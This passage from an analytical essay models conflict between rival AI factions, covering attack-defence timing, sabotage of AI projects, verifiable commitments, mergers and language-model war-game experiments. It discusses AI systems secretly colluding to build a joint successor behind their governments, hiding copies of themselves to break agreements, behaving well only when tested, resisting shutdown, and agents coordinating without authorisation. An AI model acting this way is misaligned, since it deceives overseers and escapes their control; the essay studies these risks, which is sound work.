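The Lag-Attack-Defense model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time (TT) is how long a new system takes to start acting on its own and become able to plan an attack or a defence. Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader's takeoff the second system's takeoff begins. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers a rival without a defence and always fails against a rival with one.

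The leader can attack at TT + AT, counting from the start of its own takeoff. The second system has a defence at LT + TT + DT. If both systems take equally long to take off, TT cancels, and the leader can eliminate its rival if

AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days after its takeoff ends to prepare an attack, and its rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself. The rival is safe on day 18, 12 days before the attack is ready, and the standoff continues. If the rival is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the leader strikes 57 days before the rival can defend itself.

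This condition favours the leader. If defending takes exactly as long as attacking, any lag by the rival lets the leader win. If defending takes longer, the leader wins even with no lag. The leader also wins whenever the lag is longer than the attack time, however fast the rival can build a defence.

Someone with only a rough idea of the three times can still use these comparisons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. This person puts a 90% chance on the lag being the longest of the three and a 2% chance on the defence time being the longest. The leader then has at least a 92% chance of winning. The chance could be higher, because the leader can win even when the attack time is the longest. For example, it wins by one day if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5 days.

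### Putting odds on it

A more precise method treats each time as a normal (bell-curve) variable with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from the average. The leader wins if the margin LT + DT − AT is positive.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times are independent, the variance of the margin is the sum of the squared standard deviations, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so its standard deviation is about 4.36. A margin of zero is 12 ÷ 4.36 = 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of a positive margin is about 0.003.

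In another example the averages are 60, 6 and 3, and the chance is almost 1. The first result depends heavily on how confident one is about the lag, as the third row of this table shows:

| Average lag (SD) | Average attack time (SD) | Average defence time (SD) | Average margin | Chance that the leader can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | +57 | Almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | 0.3% |
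| 15 (10) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | 13% |

The last two rows have the same averages, but greater uncertainty about the lag makes the leader's victory about forty times as likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence is fairly likely to take longer than attack, and that the lag is fairly likely to be longer than the attack time. Their evidence on attack and defence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system's software has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. A defender that invests enough to repair nearly all the flaws is much safer, so the advantage may pass to the defence as spending rises.

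Human engineers could therefore help a trailing system by repairing its flaws before anyone releases it. Scarce hardware could also help if it slows attack and defence by the same proportion without changing the lag. If an attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the rival lags by 51, the rival's defence is ready at 101, one unit too late. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready at 126, so the rival survives.

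### When an attack is worth the risk

A leader that can win might still prefer not to attack, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system weigh the probability and value of each outcome. The leader attacks if the average value of attacking is higher than the value of leaving its rival alone. As an invented example, suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and a world with a rival in it is worth 0.6.

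| What a failed attack leads to | Value to the leader | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some lost trade | 0.5 | 20% |
| Heavy losses | 0 | 60% |
| Ruinous retaliation | −2 | 87% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a failed attack would be about as good for the leader as a successful defence, since the leader faces a hostile rival either way. On that view, the leader should nearly always attack. Their comparison is doubtful if the rival can retaliate as a nuclear state can, because a failed attack would then leave the leader much worse off than staying on the defensive.

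The second system should almost always defend itself, since the effort is small compared with the harm of being caught unprepared. It could also attack the leader, but its attack is ready in time only if AT + LT < DT, and the second system has no defence if the leader strikes while it is preparing the attack.

The two systems may not know which of them is ahead. Suppose a faction is sure that it is either six months ahead of its only rival or six months behind, and thinks both equally likely. An attack takes three months to prepare and a defence takes one. If the faction leads, its attack is ready after three months and its rival's defence only after seven. If it trails, its rival's defence has already been ready for eight months when the faction can attack. Its chance of success is therefore about half, and if it trails, it may be destroyed while it prepares. If there are five factions and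 each thinks they are all equally likely to lead, each would put its own chance of being first at only one in five.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's capabilities. Fearon argues that hidden strength can lead to war, but they reach the opposite conclusion because their model allows no bargains, so uncertainty can only make an attacker hesitate. If AI factions can bargain, keeping them uncertain could cause wars instead of preventing them.

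### What changes with more rivals

A leader that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival. If it has a 90% chance against each of four rivals and the chances are independent, its chance of beating all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If all four share a weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use, the chance may stay near 90%. The actual chance could be in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a shared weakness lets the leader beat everyone, and that otherwise each attack independently has a 50% chance of success. The leader's chance against a single rival is still 90%, but its chance against all four is about 81%.

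| Rivals to beat | Independent chances | Partly shared weakness | Fully shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| 9 | 39% | 80% | 90% |

A leader that needed an 87% chance of victory would attack a single rival but not two independent ones. Extra rivals give much less protection if they resemble one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour variety among AI systems, although they concede that this would also make it harder to align them all by the same method.

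More rivals can also slow the leader down. Suppose the leader needs 10 days of full effort to prepare an attack on each rival, and every rival will have a defence on day 25. The leader can be ready to attack two rivals by day 20, but would not be ready to attack a third until day 30. A system of two or three factions would end with one survivor, while a system of five would end with three. The leader could defeat more rivals if it can reuse the same attack or use captured hardware to prepare the next one.

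These results are about avoiding a single ruler, and they do not show that all the rivals survive. Suppose the leader attacks everyone and has an independent 50% chance of eliminating each rival. In a two-faction system, it eliminates its only rival half the time. With four rivals, it eliminates all of them only about 6% of the time, but it eliminates at least one about 94% of the time. The five-faction system is therefore much more likely to avoid domination but much less likely to keep all its members, so which system is more stable depends on the kind of stability one means.

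The rivals would probably not all be equally far behind the leader. If attack and defence times are the same for everyone and the strongest follower cannot defend itself in time, neither can anyone further back. In that case, a new faction protects the balance only if it is closer to the leader than the existing rivals are.

### What the model leaves out

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's version with many agents, each system decides alone whether to attack all the others. This leaves out coalitions, which are the main danger to a third power in several of the game models. Suppose a leader needs 40 days to prepare an attack on faction C, which will have a defence in 30. If faction B helps and cuts the preparation to 20 days, C loses. With only two factions, the leader would have no one to help it.

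Trailing factions could also combine against the leader. Suppose that two of them are 20 days behind, that either one alone needs 40 days to prepare an attack, and that the leader needs 50 days to build a defence. One faction working alone would be ready on day 60, after the defence was finished. If the two shared the work and prepared in 20 days, they would be ready on day 40, before it was finished. Whether they would cooperate depends on what each expects the other to do afterwards, as it does for the powers of strength 3, 4 and 5.

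The analysis also assumes that one completed defence stops every attacker. A faction might instead need different protection against hacking, physical sabotage and the bribing of the people who run its data centres. If each of four rivals had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the faction would survive them all only about 66% of the time, compared with 90% against one. Each added rival therefore lowers a faction's chance of holding them all off, just as it lowers a leader's chance of beating them all. Where the effect on defence is strong, a faction with several rivals has a reason to strike early.

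Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their assumption that the systems never bargain on the commitment problem. A laggard gains nothing by giving the leader some of its hardware, because the leader could still attack and would then be stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects similar trouble between AI systems and humans. He argues that an AI system's abilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret, so each side may misjudge the other. Two AI factions might misjudge each other for the same reasons. However, a leader that expected to gain a lot from trade might keep an agreement, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this would favour a standoff.

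### How long the lag might be

The lag between the first AI factions would probably depend on how far apart their developers were. Comparing the release dates of similar models can give a badly wrong estimate of that distance. Suppose company X releases a model in March and company Y releases an equally good one in June. If X had been using its model internally for six months and Y released its own at once, the real lag would be nine months. If X released its model at once and Y held its own back for three months, there would be no lag. The lag that counts in the model also starts when a system begins its takeoff, which might be long before anyone outside the company hears of it.

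Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more developers to mean shorter gaps between them, because some will fill the spaces between others. If developers reached the critical level at random moments during the same year, the average gap between the first and the second would be four months with two developers, three with three and two with five. The gap could be much longer if progress came in unpredictable jumps, or shorter if developers stole one another's work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

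The same lag may matter more when progress is faster. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a project with a six-month lead needs nine months to reach the point where its AI mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. It therefore reaches superintelligence three months before a follower on the same schedule reaches even the first point.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff is irrelevant in their model, since a completed defence works however strong the attacker is. They leave open whether that is realistic. If the chance of winning depends on relative strength, the shape of the takeoff matters a great deal. A leader whose strength doubles every four months is about 1.7 times as strong as an identical follower three months behind. If its chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, that chance is 63%.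 If both double every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as strong and raises its chance to 89%.

### Sabotage before the leader finishes

States that trail in AI might try to stop the leader before it has a system capable of attacking them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction, except that the threat is to disable the other side's AI project. The rivals in this argument are states that direct AI systems, not AI systems acting for themselves.

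The argument is that if a state races towards superintelligence, it may lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, its rivals have a motive to disable the project early, much as a declining power has a motive for preventive war. A state that expects this should not start the race.

Rivals would have several ways to act, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder:

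| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training data, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling cooling systems and power supplies |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening assets unrelated to AI |

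The authors think these attacks would be much easier to carry out than to prevent. Nobody can yet defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction or recruit someone inside.

In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sabotage makes the fight start earlier. A trailing AI system can rarely attack the leader in time, because its own takeoff starts late. An existing state doesn't have to wait for its own AI to catch up, but it has to notice the project, decide and act before the project ends. Suppose a dangerous project takes 120 days, and a rival state notices it on day 60, needs 20 days to decide and 30 to prepare. It can strike on day 110. If better AI research cuts the project to 90 days and the rival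 is no faster, the strike comes 20 days too late.

Sabotage would also come too late against a misaligned system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. So MAIM might prevent a standoff between AI factions, but it would do much less to preserve one.

### Seeing the danger, agreeing on a limit and avoiding war

A state cannot sabotage a project in time if it does not know how far it has progressed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies takes little more than one undiscovered flaw in a phone or a messaging program. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, so a state could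 prove compliance without revealing its secrets.

Special hardware might make such checks more trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove how the chip had been used. Distrustful rivals could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed.

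Even with good information, the rivals have to agree on what counts as a threat. A project that is about to become dangerous may look much like one that trains a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services and to make their readiness to act well known. Rendall and colleagues, however, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself explosively, just as the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. By then, there might be very little time left for sabotage.

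Sabotaging a rival early risks an unnecessary conflict, but sabotage that comes late may fail or require force. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better cyberattacks would make missiles unnecessary, but suggest building data centres far from cities in case they don't. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

A secret attack can also leave its target overconfident in a crisis, because the target does not know its systems are compromised. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might then go to war expecting to win. A secret attack may not deter anyone either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a saboteur cover. But a state that blames its own engineers for the failure has no reason to give up the project.

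Despite these objections, sabotage can still usefully delay a rival's project, even if it does not stop it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a period in which states would have reasons to accept inspection and negotiate, and they do not expect it to last for decades.

### Sabotage when there are several rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable, so the most fearful rival sets the limit. Suppose four rivals would tolerate a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of disaster. A project with a 15% chance would provoke the first, but a state whose only rival was the second could go ahead. More rivals also make a false alarm more likely. If each rival independently has a 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack is 5% with one rival and about 19%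 with four.

That reasoning assumes that the rivals decide independently. If each expects another to take the risk, they may all hold back, and as in the volunteer's dilemma, this becomes more likely as more rivals are watching. Which effect is stronger would depend on how differently the rivals see the danger. A government convinced that a project would destroy it would not wait for the others, while governments that were only moderately worried probably would.

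The benefits would not go only to the state that paid for the sabotage. Suppose that A leads B by six months and C by twelve, and that B sets A back by eight months:

| State | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leads | 2 months behind B |
| B | 6 months behind A | Leads |
| C | 12 months behind A | 6 months behind B |

B's sabotage of A has halved C's distance from the leader, without C using any resources or angering anyone. B now leads but is the obvious target for both of the others. If C had sabotaged A itself, it would have used its own resources, angered A and handed the lead to B. C therefore has less reason than B to act, unless it can sabotage both rivals. If A and B were the only states, B would get the whole relative gain, and A would then have the same motive to sabotage B. They might hold each other back this way for some time, but one of the exchanges could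 turn into a war.

In a two-state rivalry, A would also know whom to blame. With three capable rivals, a covert attack leaves three suspects, and if A picked one at random it would retaliate against the wrong state two times out of three. This uncertainty makes sabotage less risky for the culprit and therefore more likely. It also gives one state a chance to set two others against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that AI-assisted cyberattacks in general may be hard to trace and could therefore lead to conflict between great powers.

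Inspection could reduce the need for sabotage, but it too may be easier between two sides. Aarne and Petrie think shared security hardware would be most feasible with few distrustful blocs, "ideally two". Each additional bloc would want its own processor inside the device. If the device locked whenever the processors disagreed, any bloc might be able to shut down everyone's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

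## How rival AI systems differ from rival states

Security hardware would let rivals check an agreement from the outside. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other directly, because they are software that another system can in principle read or copy and run. No government can inspect a foreign leader's mind this way. AI systems can also share an origin, improve in sudden jumps, exist without borders and act within seconds. Each of these differences affects a rivalry between two systems differently from a rivalry among several.

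### Promises that programs can keep

The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on bots that can read each other's code. If one bot can verify how another will respond, the two may cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it.

The simplest program of this kind holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise arms. If both rivals in the Prisoner's Dilemma arming game hand their decision to this program, both hold back and get 3 points each instead of 1. A rival that submits any other program gets 1 at most, because the first program arms against it. Restraint is then stable even if the rivals play only once and nobody enforces it.

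Cooperating only with an exact copy of one's own code is fragile, since one extra blank line would start an arms race. A better program runs a copy of the other one and copies its choice. But if both programs work this way, A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. One fix is to give each program a small chance, say 10%, of holding back without running the other. The chain then ends after about ten steps on average. The last program in it holds back, and every program above copies that choice. A rival that always arms gets 4 points for arming alone one time in ten and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.3, so it would do better to cooperate.

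A promise of this kind could also have prevented the war in the two-period example, because the rising side could have bound itself to keep paying the declining side after growing stronger.

The same technique can bind a faction to a threat. Suppose two factions are dividing 100 units of computing hardware, and each programs itself to fight unless it gets 60. If both commit to their demands before reading the other's code, they fight, although either would have accepted 50. More factions mean more pairs whose demands can clash.

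### One merger or a pact against the third

The better two AI factions can make binding promises, the shorter their balance of power may be, because they might merge. If they could bind themselves fully, they could build a successor together, give it goals that combine their own in proportion to their strength, hand over their hardware and shut themselves down. If each had an even chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, war would be worth 0.4 to each and the merger 0.5. Both would do better by merging, and the standoff would end peacefully.

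AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates such a merger. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese governments let their leading AI systems negotiate a peace deal. Both systems are secretly misaligned, and they design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the governments believe will serve both countries but which pursues a compromise between the systems' own goals. In the other ending, the Chinese system makes a deal with its American counterpart at the Chinese government's expense. The story shows how AI systems could reach a settlement without the knowledge of the people who thought they were in charge. It isn't evidence that this would happen, because its writers chose the outcome.

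With three factions, binding promises can make it possible for two to ally against the third, as powers of strength 3 and 4 can against a power of strength 5. If all three are equally strong, any two can take everything, but however they divide it, the third can offer one of them more. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 units each and leave C nothing. C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, which would then get nothing, can offer C 50. The bargaining stops only when two factions bind themselves to a deal, so each has a reason to sign one before the other two do.

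All three factions could merge instead, but then each would get only a third of everything. If two of them destroyed the other, they would get half each, less the damage from the fighting. The pair would do better with a three-way merger only if the fight would destroy more than a third of everything. If the faction under attack could retaliate on that scale, a three-way merger would be the more likely result.

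### Hidden copies and unreadable weights

These agreements assume that each side can tell what the other's code will do, but this is far from true of today's systems. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A rival that obtained the weights would not find a rule such as "keep the agreement" in them. It could run the system on many test cases, but the system might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

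A faction might get around this by putting a short, readable program between its model and its hardware to block any action that broke the agreement. The rival would still need to know that the program it had read was the one running. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could help verify this, but only on chips that have them.

The hardest part of verifying an agreement between AI factions is confirming that neither has hidden a copy of itself. A state cannot easily hide a second army as large as its first, but an AI faction could keep a complete copy of itself on storage that fits in a suitcase, and that copy would not be a party to the agreement. Suppose a merger gives each of two factions half of everything, and a faction that secretly keeps a copy has a 30% chance of seizing the whole once its rival has disarmed. If a failed attempt still leaves it with its half, its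 expected share is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for an honest faction. The rival can do the same calculation, so it may refuse to disarm.

A copy of an AI needs chips to run, so the factions might monitor large concentrations of hardware and hand over their own hardware in small steps. Checking gets harder with each additional faction. If each faction has an independent 10% chance of cheating, the chance that nobody cheats is 81% with two factions, 73% with three and 59% with five. A full merger therefore looks more feasible for two factions than for many. A pact between two of three factions, however, needs no more checking than a deal between the only two.

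### Rivals with a common ancestor

States have different histories, but developers may train rival AI systems on much the same text with similar methods, or build them from the same published model. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that even separately built systems may come to resemble each other, because training could keep reinforcing the goal of not being switched off. Wu expects this to lead to a stalemate between evenly matched competitors.

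AI systems with similar goals can still be rivals. Two systems that both want mathematicians to prove as many theorems as possible have little to fight over, since either one's success serves the other's goal. But if each system wants to keep itself running and both need the same chips, their goals conflict even though they can be described in the same words. Systems with a common origin are therefore likely to form a single pole in the first case and become hard rivals in the second.

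Similarity might also help rivals to trust each other. If a system expects a near-copy to reason as it does, it may conclude that if it shows restraint, the other will too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this with language models. According to its subtitle, signals of similarity can induce cooperation. In one version, both models first answer the questions in a standard benchmark test. Each then learns how similar their answers were, as a percentage, and is reminded that both are trying to maximise their own points.

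In July 2026, many agents from one developer coordinated without authorisation. This is relevant to how united a single faction might be, but it provides little evidence about relations between factions.

Common ancestry would affect two-sided and three-sided standoffs differently. Suppose each faction descends from one of four base models, all equally likely, and that factions with the same ancestor always act together:

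| Nominal rivals | All one pole | Two against one | All separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | – | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 56% | 38% |

Two rival AI factions have no standoff if they turn out to come from the same line of models. If two of three equal rivals are related in this way, the most likely result is an alliance with twice the strength of the third. An outside observer who counted three factions would expect a balance, but the third would be in danger from the start. Related factions would probably share weaknesses too, so a three-sided balance would be safer if each faction came from a different line of models.

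### Growth in jumps

Goldstein points out that steady increases in data and computing can produce sudden jumps in what an AI system can do. If there are two equal factions, any such jump by one gives it more than half of the total strength. With more factions, the fastest-growing one must grow more before it is stronger than all the others combined. If all start equal and the fastest doubles its strength every four months while the others double every six, its strength relative to each of them doubles every year.

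| Equal factions at the start | Lead over each rival needed to outweigh them all | Time until the fastest gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | At once |
| 3 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 4 | 3 times | 19 months |
| 5 | 4 times | 24 months |

The extra time helps only if the slower factions use it to combine or catch up. The fastest faction might also shorten it by absorbing one of them, and a larger group is more likely to include a faction that grows unusually fast. Even so, this is the clearest case in which the speed of AI progress favours many rivals over two.

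A jump is more dangerous the faster a discovery becomes usable power. Wu's example is nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered in 1938, years before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Wu expects rivals to use such an interval to find a counter, and expects this to take less time than achieving dominance. That assumption is hopeful, since evidence from cybersecurity suggests that defence can take longer than attack. An AI faction might also be able to turn a software discovery into an advantage without a factory.

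Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities as a remedy for conflict between AI and humans. A cap that outsiders could check would also calm rival AI factions, however many there were, because none would have to fear suddenly falling behind.

### Wars without borders

AI factions need data centres and power plants, which stand on someone's land, but they do not need territory of their own. One faction might run in thirty countries, and two rival factions might run in the same building.

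Goldstein argues that a lack of territory makes a war harder to limit. States limit their wars using focal points, which are solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. One focal point in the Korean War was the Yalu River between Korea and China. American aircraft mostly did not bomb north of it, and the ground fighting stayed on the peninsula. Borders, cities, civilians and prisoners all provide such limits because both sides have them. AI systems may have none of these, so humans and AI systems might fail to limit a war even if both wanted to.

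Two AI factions would be more like each other than either is like a state, so they might agree on their own limits to conflict, such as never deleting a rival's last copy or staying out of certain networks. But a breach could be harder to detect than an army crossing a river, because a faction may take weeks to discover an intruder in its software and longer to identify it.

This difference weakens Waltz's case for two powers in particular, because he could accept their overreactions only if the resulting wars stayed limited. If wars between AI factions were hard to limit, overreaction could lead to the war he thought two powers would avoid. The number of rivals also matters, because each additional party has to recognise the same limits. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, which would create some of the missing focal points.

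### Decisions too fast for mediators

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites earlier warnings that algorithms may outpace human deliberation, and that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which nuclear stability depends. Mediation is especially vulnerable to speed. The ambassadors who met in London during the Balkan wars had months to draw Albania's borders. If two AI factions could finish a war in an hour, a human mediator would not have time to arrange talks.

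Human mediators are one of the main reasons to expect peace among many powers, but AI factions would lose them whether there were two factions or five. A third AI faction could negotiate as fast as the other two, so a system with many factions might keep some mediation that a system with two would lack. The third faction would have its own stake in the outcome, though, and might prefer to let its rivals weaken each other.

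Making decisions faster also makes accidents more frequent. If one dangerous decision in a million goes wrong, two governments that make ten such decisions a day between them should expect an accident about once in 270 years. Two AI factions that made ten a second, with the same error rate, should expect one about every 28 hours. The factions could agree in advance to wait an hour before answering any attack, so that humans or slower systems could investigate, but this would be dangerous for a faction that might not survive the hour.

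### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No one can observe rival AI factions yet, but researchers have had language models play rival powers. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

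Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, described to them in words, without numbers. Each side announced what it intended before choosing its action, so it could bluff. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

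| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to take advantage of its restraint. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot be sure the deadline alone caused the change, but a model that looked safe in one setting was still dangerous in another.

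In the games between copies of the same model, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by turn 4, and one had knocked out the other by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. The Claude copies shared every weight, but that did not make them allies once they had opposing roles. For rival AI systems, the goals each one pursues may matter more than whether they come from the same developer.

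Unlike Waltz's two superpowers, these models did not become cautious in every crucial case. That is weak evidence against his theory, because the set-up encouraged boldness. The instructions described one side's leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne counts the models' reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that shifts in power cause wars, but in at least one case Claude was repeating the scenario's words. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues more generally that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate.

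Rerunning the games might also change the results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases (42% for DeepSeek-V3.2), it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others.

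The wording of the question also affected the answers. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or strike when North Korea was the decision-maker, compared with 10% when the United States was. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning the option of a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's share by about 8 percentage points, but made little difference for several other models.

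In the benchmark, every model chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, compared with 95% of Payne's games. The figures measure different things, because Payne's games gave both sides many turns to use nuclear weapons, while the benchmark asked a single question with no opponent. The back-and-forth of a contest, or the way Payne framed it, may therefore drive much of the escalation. Payne ran only one game for each scenario and pairing, so it would be hard to tell a model's settled tendency from a chance result.

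### Adding a third player

Only one of these experiments comes close to comparing two rivals with three. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, each agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The outcomes ranked in the same order as in the arming game, with attacking in place of arming. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

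Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time and ran 80 games of each kind, 20 with each model. The last column of the table follows from his counts of attackers.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% |
| Two agents, told that there are ten periods | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 43% | 26% |

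If the true rates of war with two and three agents were the same, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because one attacker is enough for a war and a third agent adds another possible attacker. If two independent agents produce a war in 65% of games, three equally aggressive ones would do so in about 79%. But a larger share of agents also attacked in the three-agent games. Sonnet changed most clearly, with no wars in its 20 two-agent games and six in its 20 three-agent games. In their written reasoning, agents in the three-agent games also expressed more worry that another agent would strike first.

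The experiment gives some support to the view that three rivals are more dangerous than two. It is much weaker evidence about a balance of power, because an attack in this game has no particular target. Agents cannot form an alliance, protect a victim, leave the fighting to someone else or build up their strength, which are the ways a third power is supposed to help or harm. The payoffs also had to change slightly to fit a third player. All the agents in a game apparently ran on the same model, so the three rivals had a common origin. Chupilkin checked that the effects held for different models, but he does not claim they would be the same size with other wordings of the prompt.

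Telling the agents when the game would end had a larger effect than adding a player. An agent that knows period 10 is the last has no future cooperation to protect, so it should attack then. Its rival expects this and has no reason to hold back in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In 60 of the 80 games, war broke out in the first period. States rarely know when they will end, but an AI system may know when its developer plans to replace it. Two factions that expected to lose everything on a fixed date would be unlikely to keep the peace.

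Other experiments have more players, but none varies the number of rivals to test whether their balance lasts. In a 2024 study that Stanford HAI describes, a single model ran all eight simulated nations in each game. The study tested five models, all now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of them escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses six anonymous nations in all 90 of its 14-turn simulations, and a single model again runs every nation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same geopolitical simulations that American university students had played, which allows a comparison with humans. However, the simulations differ in plot and cast, so they cannot isolate the effect of an extra player.

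In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers compete for Europe as it was before the First World War, and nobody can win quickly without help. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including its negotiations. Larger models did best, and smaller ones played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model trained for the version without negotiation, which controlled one power against six copies of an opponent. It won 22% of its games, while an average player would win at most one in seven, or 14%. It survived without winning in 50% and was eliminated in 27%. Strong play therefore did not guarantee survival among seven powers, but these games offer no comparison with two.

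*SPIN-Bench* (2025) varies the number of players, with two to five models controlling the powers on the Diplomacy board, but it measures how well each model plans, not how long a balance lasts. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is closer to the subject because it analyses which groups of models will stay together. But it treats them as teams working on tasks and assumes that each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A power that feared attack would care at least as much about who had joined the other side.

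No experiment appears to have varied only the number of AI rivals while letting them form alliances. A direct test would keep the models, total strength and wording the same, play hundreds of games with two, three and four rivals, and let attackers choose their targets. It would also need a version in which promises are binding. Chupilkin allowed messages only in games between two agents, which used them to keep the peace in 46 of 80 games. Three agents that could exchange messages might keep the peace as often, or two of them might use the messages to plan an attack on the third.

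## What room each arrangement leaves humans

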